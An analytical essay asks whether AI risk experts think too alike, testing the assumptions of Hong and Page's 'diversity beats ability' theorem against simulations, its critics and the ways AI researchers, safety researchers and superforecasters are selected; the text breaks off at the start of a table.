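# Are AI risk experts too alike? Testing an assumption of the "diversity beats ability" theorem

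## The claim that the best experts think alike, and who the AI risk experts are

The "diversity beats ability" theorem comes from Hong and Page's (2004) *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which showed that under certain conditions a random team from a large pool of capable people solves problems better than a team of the pool's best individual performers. In their example, an organisation tests 1,000 applicants for a hard job, and all of them prove capable, scoring between 60% and 90%. Hong and Page argue, contrary to common sense, that twenty applicants hired at random can do better than the twenty with the highest scores, and they support this with a computer simulation and a mathematical proof. In a large enough pool, the top scorers come to resemble one another in how they work, so the twentieth has little to add to the first.

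Political theorists used the result to argue against leaving decisions to experts. Cremer and Kemp (2021) later cited it in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk studies, the small academic field concerned with threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Carla Zoe Cremer worked in the field at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge. They write that the field would predict better if it took in people who think differently, and that it is neither fair nor safe for a "homogenous group of experts" to try to influence powerful decision-makers directly. They also state the result more strongly than its originators do, claiming without conditions that gains in accuracy from diversity outweigh gains from individual accuracy.

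Some colleagues agreed. In the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, researchers who had met at a workshop in May 2023 conceded that their field did not yet have the variety of methods and perspectives it needs. Others doubt that democracy is the solution. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons question whether it always minimizes existential risk.

The case against the experts depends on the factual assumption that they think alike. Hong and Page say that an ideal team would be both able and diverse. If the leading experts on AI risk already approach the question in very different ways, the theorem gives no reason to prefer a broader group.

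### What "alike" means in the theorem

Hong and Page define diversity narrowly, as differences in how people represent a problem and how they search for an answer. They allow that race, gender, age or training may influence these differences.

A *perspective* is the way a person represents the possible solutions. In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007) gives the example of a cook whose squash soup tastes bland. The cook reaches for the cumin, notices the curry in the next jar, and chooses it instead. If the jars had been arranged by colour, the cook might have chosen cinnamon. The order of the rack is the cook's perspective because it determines which spices are next to each other. A *heuristic* is the rule a person uses to search, in this case "try the jar next door".

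After adding curry, the cook tries the jars on either side and finds that neither would improve the soup. The soup is now at a *local optimum*, meaning that this cook cannot improve it by this method, although the rack holds the spices for a better soup. Twenty cooks with the same rack and the same habit would all stop at the same jar. A cook who sorts spices by colour might not, and once she has improved the soup, the others can continue from there. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, calls this "baton-passing". He thinks this mechanism is the part worth keeping, because the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases.

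The *top group* is the twenty problem solvers with the highest individual scores. A group can get stuck only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member, so the weakness of a top group depends on how much its members' local optima overlap. Page's short explanation of the theorem is that the best problem solvers "all get stuck in the same places".

### From hiring to democracy

Page brought the idea to general readers in *The Difference* (2007), largely as a lesson for organisations. The book warned that a firm that hired only the top students from the leading engineering schools would get smart people who might all have had similar training. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, used the result to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argued that democratic procedures are likely to decide better than alternatives "such as a council of experts or a benevolent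 dictator", a passage quoted in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), which notes how heavily she relies on Hong and Page. Landemore's *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) condenses her reasoning. She argues that variety of thinking matters more than individual ability when a group deliberates, and that the easiest way to get variety is to let more people in. Picking the best and brightest tends to reduce it, she says, because people from the same school and trade think more alike. She concludes that numbers matter more than ability, which goes beyond Hong and Page, who compared teams of equal size, and she grants that larger numbers will not always bring more variety. Her remark about school and trade bears on AI risk experts, but she makes it in a parenthesis, without evidence. The question has some practical weight because Landemore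 advises OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, according to the biography printed with her lecture *From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators* (2025).

### Three kinds of AI risk expert

An *AI risk expert* is anyone people consult as an authority on catastrophic risk from AI. Surveys and forecasting studies draw on three kinds of expert, who claim to know rather different things.

*AI researchers* build and study AI systems, in universities and in companies. They claim to know how the technology works and where it is heading. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, are examples. But someone can know how to build a system without having studied how it might cause a disaster. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to core AI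 safety concepts, and that the people least familiar with those concepts were also the least worried.

*AI safety researchers* are people whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI. They study questions such as how to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and how to notice when it doesn't. Their claim to expertise is that they have thought hardest about how people could lose control of such systems. The line between them and AI researchers in general is blurred. Bengio, for example, made his name as an AI researcher and has since turned to safety.

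*Superforecasters* are generalists who earned the label through top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that would be settled within months or a few years. They are skilled at putting probabilities on uncertain events, but they may have no special knowledge of AI. Nobody knows how well accuracy in forecasting next year's elections carries over to forecasting a new technology several decades out.

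Specialists and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, described the two groups it had brought together as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), half of the 170 participants were superforecasters and half were subject specialists, typically from university departments, research laboratories or think tanks. They debated 59 questions. Each person first forecast alone and then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Most spent dozens of hours on the work. The specialists covered existential risks of every sort, so the tournament's figures for "experts" do not always describe people who know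 about AI.

### Catastrophe, extinction and p(doom)

In the main forecasting studies, a *catastrophe* is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is over 800 million people at today's population. *Extinction* is a fall of the human population below 5,000, so a forecast of extinction could come true even if a few small groups survived.

*P(doom)*, a much looser term, is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, one of several that Cremer and Kemp criticise as vague, also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A permanent dictatorship could qualify even with billions of people still alive. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for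 existential catastrophe as an estimate for extinction.

Individual experts differ even more in how they define the outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of their statements. Bengio spoke in 2023 of the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, spoke of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". In a 2023 survey, people at top AI conferences answered a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction, assuming someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. These are answers to different questions, which accounts for some of the difference between any two p(doom) figures.

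### The argument in four premises

Cremer and Kemp do not set their case out step by step, but with AI risk experts in the place of the top group, Hong and Page's reasoning comes to this:

1. One measure of ability decides who becomes an AI risk expert.
2. Selection on one measure makes the experts' methods alike.
3. Experts with similar methods get stuck in the same places.
4. Adding more such experts therefore helps little.

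Each premise could be true of one kind of expert and false of another. A premise could also hold within each kind but fail for a panel that mixes them. For example, if twenty superforecasters all reason in one way and twenty AI safety researchers all reason in another, a panel of ten from each group would use more diverse methods than either group of twenty. A single verdict on "the experts" would hide these differences.

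Even if all four premises were true, they would not show that the general public judges AI risk better than the experts do. The theorem compares a top group with a random group, both drawn from a pool of people who are all competent at the problem. Page says nobody should expect anthropologists and economists let loose in a physics laboratory to produce cold fusion. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes the theorem and Landemore's use of it, and one of its main complaints is carelessness on such points. If the premises hold, they imply only that a panel on AI risk would gain more from a competent outsider with a different method than from another expert of the usual sort.

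There is also a question of what problem the experts are solving. Looking for ways in which AI might cause disaster, or for safeguards against them, is a search, and Hong and Page's model is a model of search. Stating a p(doom) is a forecast, and for forecasts Page has a separate theorem. If a group averages its members' forecasts, then

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts.

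He illustrates it with seven analysts who predicted the first dozen picks of the 2005 American football draft. Their average error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the averaged prediction had an error of only 34.4. The equation is true of any set of forecasts, whether or not the best forecasters resemble one another, so it doesn't support the four premises.

### Far apart in their answers, close in their lives

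On the face of it, the charge that the experts think alike is wrong, because their estimates of p(doom) vary so widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts it at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Differences of a factor of ten or more are common. Experts who had all got stuck in the same place would be unlikely to disagree this much.

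Yet many of these people share teachers, employers and friends. LeCun and Bengio, who disagree sharply about the danger, were colleagues at Bell Labs in the 1990s, wrote papers together and shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Cremer and Kemp say that most of the existential risk field is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that a disproportionate share of its money comes from millionaires and billionaires.

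The two observations are compatible because people can use the same method and reach different answers, and the theorem is about differences in method. Suppose two people both estimate p(doom) by splitting the path to disaster into the same six steps and multiplying the probabilities. One gives each step 90% and arrives at 53%, while the other gives each step 40% and arrives at 0.4%. Their estimates differ more than a hundredfold, but if the real danger doesn't involve those six steps, both have missed it.

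## Why the best problem solvers end up alike in Hong and Page's model

An example with three problem solvers and four possible solutions shows how two good problem solvers can do worse than a pair that includes a bad one. The solutions, A, B, C and D, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each problem solver, which Hong and Page call an agent, starts from some solution and keeps moving to better ones until its method finds no improvement. The table shows the solution at which each agent stops.

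| Start | Worth | Agent 1 stops at | Agent 2 stops at | Agent 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | C | C | A |
| B | 0.5 | C | B | B |
| C | 0.75 | C | C | D |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |
| Average worth of stopping points | | 0.8125 | 0.75 | 0.6875 |

The bottom row shows each agent's ability, assuming all four starts are equally likely. Agent 1 is the best and agent 3 the worst. When agents work in pairs, each starts where the other stopped. Agents 1 and 2 together still score 0.8125, because agent 2 cannot improve on any solution where agent 1 stops. Agent 3 cannot improve on A or B, but it can get from C to D when agent 1 stops at C, so agents 1 and 3 together reach D from every start and score 1. Even the two weakest agents score 0.875 as a pair, more than the two strongest. A pair picked at random scores about 0.90 on average.

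Agents 1 and 2 do badly together because every local optimum of agent 1 is also a local optimum of agent 2. The example assumes this, but a general argument needs an explanation of why selecting for high scores would produce it. Hong and Page offer two explanations, a simulation and a proof. They work quite differently, and the simulation is the better evidence.

### The simulation

In the simulation, the possible solutions are 2,000 points on a circle. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100, so an agent can't predict a point's value from those of its neighbours. An agent is a list of three different step lengths, each between 1 and 12. For example, the agent (1, 4, 11) at point 100 first looks at point 101. If that is no better, it looks at 104. If 104 is better, it moves there and looks eleven steps on, at 115, then returns to the start of its list. It stops when none of its three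 steps leads to a higher value. The order of the steps matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. They all see the same circle, so they share a perspective and differ only in their heuristics.

Hong and Page had every agent search from each of the 2,000 points and ranked the agents by the average value they reached. They put the ten best into one group and ten agents drawn at random into another. Within a group the agents took turns. The first searched until it got stuck, the second began at that point, and so on round the group until none of the ten could find an improvement. They also ran the contest with groups of twenty, and with steps of up to 20, which raises the number of possible agents to 6,840. These are their averages over 50 trials:

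| | Top group's score | Random group's score | Gap | Top group's measured diversity | Random group's measured diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 | 71% | 91% |
| Twenty agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 | 75% | 91% |
| Ten agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 | 74% | 94% |

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reproduced this result in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They used groups of nine on 1,000 random circles, and the random group won 97.6% of the time.

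The agents hardly differ in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best of the 1,320 scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 as individuals and the ten random agents 85.6, so choosing at random lowered average individual ability by only 1.5 points. Working as a group then added about 9 points to the random agents' score and about 6 to the top agents'. An organisation whose applicants differed this little would risk almost nothing by choosing at random, but it would risk more if its worst applicants were hopeless.

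With twenty agents in each group, the gap halves because the top group gains 1.22 points while the random group gains 0.19. There are only 1,320 agents to choose from, so a larger top group reaches further down the ranking and includes more varied agents.

The top group in the simulation is less diverse than the random group, but it isn't uniform. Hong and Page selected its members on score alone, yet the winners had a good deal in common. Grim and colleagues' lists of the nine best agents on each of ten random circles show why. All nine use the steps 4 and 12 on the first circle, but none of the winners on the second or third uses either. Each random circle happens to favor certain step lengths, so the agents with those steps score highest. Grim and colleagues think "luckiest" might be a better word for such agents than "best", since a high score on one random circle doesn't help predict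 the score on the next.

### A faulty measure of diversity

The diversity figures in the table come from a crude index. For two agents with k steps each, Hong and Page define it as

diversity = (k − number of places in which the two lists match) / k,

and a group's diversity is the average over all its pairs. They illustrate it with the agents (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6). The lists match in no place, so the index is 1, the highest possible.

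Yet both agents check the points 5, 6 and 9 steps ahead and stop when none of them is better, so they have exactly the same local optima. They may take different routes and stop at different points from the same start, but neither can improve on a point where the other is stuck. Adding one to a group that already has the other therefore doesn't get the group past any point where it would have stopped.

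This flaw makes the top group look more varied than it is. The 1,320 agents use only 220 different sets of steps, each in six possible orders. All six orders of a set have the same local optima, so they tend to score about equally well, and when one ranks near the top, the others often do too. On one of the circles that Grim and colleagues list, six of the nine best agents are the six orders of 2, 6 and 11, and the other three are orders of 6, 9 and 11. The index gives this group a diversity of 79%, although its nine members have only two different sets of local optima. On each of the ten circles, the nine best agents use between two and five different sets of steps.

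A better measure is coverage, the number of different steps a group's members have between them. On those ten circles, the nine winners use between four and seven of the twelve steps, while nine agents drawn at random would use about eleven on average.

How diversity is measured settles one of the main disputes about the simulation. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the whole result, arguing that the random group wins because it is random and that its diversity is irrelevant. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. To test this explanation, she built groups with the highest possible diversity index, and every one scored below the median of 200 random groups. She reasoned that if diversity were the cause, more of it should have helped.

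Grim and colleagues reply that her groups scored high only on a bad index. They built groups without randomness to cover as many different steps as possible, and those groups clearly beat the random ones. They report that one of them, Daniel Singer, reached a similar conclusion in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019).

Thompson's own data support them. She printed the ten best agents from one run, in which steps could be up to 20, beside ten random ones. The two groups score similarly on the index, at 89% and 97%, but the best agents together use ten of the twenty possible steps, while the random agents use nineteen.

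### How the proof makes the top group uniform

Hong and Page's theorem drops the circle and the steps. An agent becomes a rule φ that takes any starting solution x to the solution φ(x) at which the agent stops. V(x) is the worth of a solution, and one solution, x*, is worth more than all the others. The theorem has these assumptions:

- An agent never makes things worse, and searching again from where it stopped gains it nothing: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
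- The problem is difficult: no agent reaches x* from every start.
- The agents are diverse: for every solution except x*, at least one agent moves away from it.
- One agent has a higher average score than any other.

Hong and Page then draw agents at random from this set repeatedly, so the same agent can turn up many times. They prove that, with probability one, there is a number N₁ and a larger number N such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn agents does better than a group of the N₁ individually best agents out of N.

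The three agents at the start of this section meet all the assumptions, so they can illustrate the general case. Suppose 1,000 people apply for twenty jobs, and each applicant is equally likely to be a copy of agent 1, agent 2 or agent 3. If we hire twenty at random, the chance is above 99.9% that they include at least one copy of agent 1 and one of agent 3. Such a group reaches D from every start. If we hire the top twenty instead, they will all be copies of agent 1, because about 333 of the applicants are. Together they score 0.8125, the same as one of them alone.

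The general proof works the same way. As the random group grows, it becomes certain to include someone who can help wherever the others get stuck. Once the pool is large enough, it contains more copies of the best agent than the top group has places, so those copies fill the group.

The top group is therefore uniform because of duplicates. Agent 2, whose method does resemble agent 1's, isn't in the group. In the simulation, every agent occurs only once, so the top agents must resemble each other for some other reason.

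This is Thompson's main objection. In her version, each throw of a die picks one of six agents. Fifty throws will very probably produce a group containing all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 throws will very probably be fifty copies of the best agent. She says it is no surprise that the best agent plus some others should beat copies of the best agent alone. A firm could not apply the theorem to its applicants, because the theorem needs a pool with many copies of each one.

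Hong and Page describe the identical top group as "an artifact of the finite version" of their proof. They chose that version because it is simpler. In the general version, they say, the best agents are similar but not necessarily identical "under reasonable conditions". They refer the reader to their 2002 working paper for those conditions.

The reply is partly fair, since nobody should reject a theorem just because its simplest version is artificial. But the argument then depends on the unstated conditions. They must somehow rule out agents who score equally well in different ways, because otherwise agents with nearly the same score need not have nearly the same method.

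### Equal scores, opposite methods

Such agents are easy to construct, and Álvaro Romaniega does so in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. He argues that Hong and Page assumed that the best problem solvers are alike, and that Page then presents this as a discovery.

In an example from Romaniega, the solutions A, B, C and D are instead worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One agent moves from A or B to C and gets stuck there. The other stays put at A or B but moves from C to D. Each scores 0.625 on average, and together they always reach D. If these two tie for first place, the top group contains both, no group can beat it, and the theorem fails. Hong and Page had written that such ties cannot happen if no two solutions are worth the same and every start is equally likely, but this example meets both conditions and still produces a tie.

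Exact ties are rare, so the assumption of a single best agent may nearly always hold, but a tiny difference in scores is enough to satisfy it. If C is worth 0.51 instead of 0.5, the first agent scores 0.6325 and the second still scores 0.625. There is again a single best agent, so the theorem holds. In a large enough pool, copies of the first agent take every top place, and the whole group gets stuck at C. A difference of less than one hundredth in the scores has replaced a perfect top group with a uniform one, although neither agent's method has changed.

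Romaniega points out that in practice people estimate ability with error, so several different problem solvers would probably share the top places. He also notes that if nobody could fill more than one place, the top group could include the agents who make the random group succeed.

He is right that the proof doesn't support the claim that selection makes experts alike. The simulation does give it some support, because the best problem solvers there turned out to be alike.

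Thompson shows that the theorem can't explain what happens in the simulation, although Hong and Page intended it to. The theorem assumes that some agent can move on from any point except the highest. From the second-highest point on the circle, an agent can only move to the highest, and only if it lies within twelve steps ahead. On a random circle of 2,000 points, this happens less than 1% of the time. Otherwise every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point, which contradicts the assumption. Grim and colleagues, who defend the simulation, accept that it does not meet this assumption.

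Thompson also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. If two solutions can have the same value, agents may move back and forth between them without ever improving. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes this, and Grim and colleagues note that Page's 2007 book had already added an assumption that was enough to deal with the problem. They cite replies by Page in 2015 and Daniel Kuehn in 2017, and judge that Thompson's remaining points do little damage to political theorists' use of the result. Unlike the duplicates, this error has no bearing on whether the best problem solvers are alike.

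Two philosophers, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), make a milder complaint in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They accept that the proof is valid and does depend on diversity, but they call the claim weak because the theorem establishes only that some suitable numbers N₁ and N exist. It gives no reason to think that twenty and 1,000 are such numbers. Those numbers were suitable in the worked example because there were only three kinds of agent. With 1,320 equally common kinds, a firm would need about 26,400 applicants to expect twenty copies of the best.

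### Problems with a pattern

Nobody can be an expert on random circles, because nothing learned from one helps on the next. Real problems are usually more orderly. For example, a small change to a good engine design tends to give another fairly good design.

Grim and colleagues therefore made the circle smoother. They gave random values only to some points and joined these with straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points given random values. A factor of zero gives Hong and Page's original circle, and a factor of ten gives one with long slopes. Random groups of nine beat the top groups up to a factor of about 4. Beyond that the top groups won, though never by much. At a factor of 6, the top groups scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756.

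The top groups were as repetitive on smoother problems as before, so greater variety does not explain why they won. At a smoothing factor of 10, all the winning agents use the step 12 and 97% of them use the step 1, so almost all share two of their three steps. The same two steps win on one smooth circle after another, which suggests that the winners share a skill, whereas on the random circles they had shared luck. A step of 1 lets an agent climb any slope to the top, and a step of 12, the longest available, gives it the best chance of crossing a valley.

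So in this model the best agents end up alike on every kind of problem, but their similarity does harm only on some kinds. This weakens the argument against experts, though its supporters tend to overlook it. Even if critics proved that AI risk experts all think the same way, they would still have to show that the experts share a blind spot rather than competence.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, changed the circle in a different way and found much the same. Among the random values they hid a staircase, a series of rising values that an agent can climb if it has the right steps. The top groups generally did better, especially when the groups were small and climbing the staircase required few different steps. Random groups were slightly ahead when the groups were large and the climb required many. The top groups were again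 repetitive, and as the groups grew, they accumulated duplicate steps faster than the random ones did.

Romaniega turns a similar idea into a theorem, "ability trumps diversity". The members of his able group all know the answer from certain starting points and agree there. His diverse group can offer a different view almost everywhere, but it is slightly less able and its members can block one another. Under these assumptions, the able group does better. He doesn't claim that this result applies to society. He wants to show how much the outcome depends on the choice of assumptions, which is as true of his theorem as of Hong and Page's.

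The length of the agents' steps also matters. Grim and colleagues found that random groups recover their lead on a smooth circle if the agents can take longer steps. With a smoothing factor of 8, random groups overtake groups of top agents when steps can be up to 24 long, and the longest step generally has to be very roughly three times the smoothing factor. Grim and colleagues also found that it makes a large difference whether agents take turns or search at the same time, though Hong and Page had reported that it seemed to make none. Random groups do much better if all the agents search from the same point and then all continue from the best point that any of them found. In many settings, groups that mixed top agents with random ones did better than groups of either kind alone, as the best and the worst agent did in the worked example.

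Reijula and Kuorikoski offer a simpler explanation, which can account for at most part of the original result. With steps of up to 12, the members of a random group of ten together have all twelve steps nearly half the time. Such a group tries everything any agent could try, so no group can beat it, however skilled. A win of this kind would mean little for a hard question like AI risk, where no panel could hold every possible method. But in Hong and Page's results, random groups won by a larger margin with steps of up to 20, even though ten random agents then have only about sixteen of the twenty steps on average.

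Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older model of Hong and Page's, in which a solution is a row of yes-or-no answers and an agent has a few rules, each of which flips certain answers. They found no systematic difference between top groups and random ones. But diversity can't help much in this model. Applying the same rule twice restores the original answers, so an agent with four rules can never reach more than sixteen solutions, and adding another agent makes few new ones reachable. Ability doesn't help either, because the solutions' values are random. The null result shows that the effect doesn't appear in every reasonable-looking model, but it is poor evidence that diversity is useless.

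The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson gives the most modest reading of Hong and Page's results. A coach who picks a relay team takes the fastest runners, and people tend to conclude that one should always staff a team with the best individuals. Mayo-Wilson says the results show that this is not a logical truth, since it fails in at least one model of group work. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues also object to how philosophers have used the model in arguments about democracy. Barrett thinks critics go too far when they dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. He may be right, but we can learn from the model only what to look for in a group of experts, not whether a particular group has it.

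### What a real group of experts would have to be like

For the best problem solvers to end up alike, there would have to be many more candidates than places, as in the model, where ten agents are chosen from 1,320. But a large pool isn't enough by itself. Hong and Page write that the very best must become similar as the pool grows, but their own figures don't show this. When they raised the longest step from 12 to 20, the pool grew fivefold, and the top group's measured diversity rose slightly, from 71% to 74%, staying about 20 points below the random group's. This isn't a clean test, because the number of possible steps grew along with the pool. Still, it fits the logic of the proof, in which the top group becomes uniform because the pool fills up with more copies of the same few agents. A thousand newcomers would make the top of a field more uniform if they had all learned the existing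 methods, but might not if they brought methods of their own.

The top group would also have to be small compared with the pool, so that it fills up before it includes people who work differently. Going from ten agents to twenty halved the random group's lead. But a random group needs enough members to cover many methods. Grim and colleagues tried groups of three, six and nine, and the top agents did better relative to the random ones in smaller groups. The random group's advantage is therefore largest at a middling group size, and nobody can say in advance what size that is for a real problem.

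For the experts in a profession to end up alike in this way, one measure of ability would have to decide who gets in. In the simulation, that measure is the score on a single circle, and the top scorers together use between four and seven of the twelve steps. A group made up of the top scorer from each of several circles can be much more varied. The agents that Grim and colleagues list first for their ten circles together use eleven of the twelve steps, almost as many as a random group would. A profession that people can enter through several kinds of achievement would look more like this group than like Hong and Page's ten best.

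Finally, the experts would have to get stuck in the same places. Outward signs are a poor guide to whether they do. The agents (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) have different numbers in every position, yet their local optima are identical. Similarly, two AI risk experts with different vocabularies, employers and politics may overlook the same route to disaster, so that neither can help the other see it. Colleagues who trained in the same laboratory may still notice what each other misses.

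## Whether AI risk experts are selected on one measure of ability

Hong and Page scored all their agents on the same problem and took the highest scorers. Superforecasters earn their title in much the same way, but nobody ranks AI researchers or AI safety researchers by how well they judge catastrophic risk. So whether the first premise holds, that one measure of ability decides who becomes an AI risk expert, depends on the kind of expert.

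### AI researchers

Before 2025, most surveys of AI experts sampled people who had published at leading AI and computer science conferences, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Publishing there takes skill at machine learning. For example, reviewers might accept a paper because its training method beats older ones on a standard test.

This selects experts on nearly a single measure, but it measures the wrong ability for Hong and Page's argument. Their top agents were alike because the same steps worked well on the problem the group then had to solve. If a firm hired accountants for their running times, it would get fast runners whose accounting methods were as varied as before. The comparison exaggerates, because knowing how AI systems work is somewhat relevant to what could go wrong with them, and people who learned it from the same papers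 may picture the systems in the same way. But reviewers ask for something new, so a researcher who only repeated her colleagues' methods would struggle to publish.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began its monthly surveys in June 2025, defines experts more broadly. Its organisers wanted the people "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult", and looked for them in four places:

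- Computer scientists qualified through highly cited work or top-rated conference papers.
- Economists qualified through citations, attendance at conferences on the economics of AI, or membership of an established panel of economists.
- People in industry qualified by contributing to leading AI models or by working for companies that had raised a great deal of money.
- Policy specialists qualified by working at institutions prominent in debates about AI.

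The organisers also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. Anyone recommended had to meet one of the other criteria or have more than 1,000 citations, or 300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers. 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

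A panel like this resembles a group of the top scorers from several of Hong and Page's circles. Such a group was much more varied than the ten best scorers from one circle. The panel's members share prominence, which a person can gain without being right about the future.

Experts are also selected by their willingness to answer surveys. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those the organisers first set out to reach but 28% of those who responded. The share working at top AI companies fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by weighting some answers more heavily, and their main results hardly changed.

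The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament admitted its specialists for their knowledge of a subject, not necessarily AI. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *#200* (2024), Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, says that about ten were experts on nuclear risk. The specialists did not have to show any forecasting ability.

### AI safety researchers

People usually enter AI safety through a research fellowship, a job or a grant. There is no entrance exam, and in each case someone already in the field decides whether the applicant looks promising. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has no separate category for AI safety researchers, who could enter it as computer scientists, employees of AI companies or policy specialists.

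Ten fellowships and five funders that choose people separately would still apply the same measure of ability if they all had the same idea of what good safety research looks like. Recruitment through personal networks would have a similar effect. Judges also can't select people by results, because nobody can check whether an applicant's earlier work has made a catastrophe less likely. They have to assess the quality of the arguments and the technical work instead, which may favor applicants who reason as they do.

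AI safety researchers also select themselves. Few people who think advanced AI is harmless would devote a career to preventing its harms. This self-selection favors people who already hold a particular conclusion. It has no counterpart in Hong and Page's model, where agents have methods but no opinions. It would make researchers' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe more alike, but not necessarily their methods.

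### Superforecasters and the Brier score

The score that picks out superforecasters is the *Brier score*, which measures how far a person's probabilities were from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, take the gap between the forecast and the outcome for "yes", do the same for "no", square both gaps and add them. The outcome that occurs counts as 1 and the other as 0. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who puts an event at 90%:

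- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Lower Brier scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Some researchers count only one of the two squared errors, which halves every score.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.42. If she says 90%, it worsens to 0.50, because the added penalty if the event doesn't happen outweighs the gain if it does.

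The Good Judgment Project, co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, used this score in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before 2012. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. After the first year, in which 85 questions counted towards the scores, the project picked the five best forecasters from each of twelve experimental groups. It called these sixty people superforecasters and put them into five teams of twelve.

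The project made a similar selection at the end of each year, taking roughly the top 2%. *Book Review* (2016), a blog essay on Tetlock's work, points out that this is a cut-off and doesn't show that superforecasters are a distinct type of person. The company Good Judgment Inc. also adds to the pool of superforecasters the most accurate users of its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. Most superforecasters come from the original tournament. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel recruited sixty from the company's list.

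Even superforecasters are selected on more than their accuracy score. Tournament participants were volunteers who needed a university degree and had to take about two hours of tests. They were 83% male, and 64% had some postgraduate training. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) stresses that superforecasters are only about 1.5% of people who had already chosen to take part. The score also rewards persistence, because it averages a person's accuracy over every day a question is open. In the second year, superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

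Still, the superforecasters are the AI risk experts most like Hong and Page's top group. The main difference is that the tournament seems to have measured skill, whereas the winners on a random circle were lucky. Lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the superforecasters did. This evidence is weaker because the superforecasters started working in elite teams that same year, and good teammates could have made up for fading luck.

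### Whether selection by accuracy makes forecasters alike

The best forecasters do share some characteristics. *The psychology of intelligence analysis (2015)* compared participants' test results and habits with their accuracy. The most accurate were better at inductive reasoning and detecting patterns, more open-minded, more flexible in their thinking, and more knowledgeable about geopolitics. People who share these abilities and attitudes may still use different methods, and their flexibility could even make that more likely.

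Selection also explains only part of superforecasters' accuracy. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, attribute it to ability, skills specific to forecasting, motivation and a stimulating environment, and conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Any likeness among them could therefore come from selection or develop later, if training taught them the same techniques or teammates persuaded one another.

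*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) is the best attempt to separate these influences. It divides forecasting error into three parts. *Bias* is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Lack of *information* means missing evidence that bears on the outcome. *Noise* is random variation unrelated to the outcome, as when someone reacts to an irrelevant news story. The table shows how much changes in each part contributed to greater accuracy thirty days before a question was settled, as a percentage of the first group's expected Brier score.

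| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
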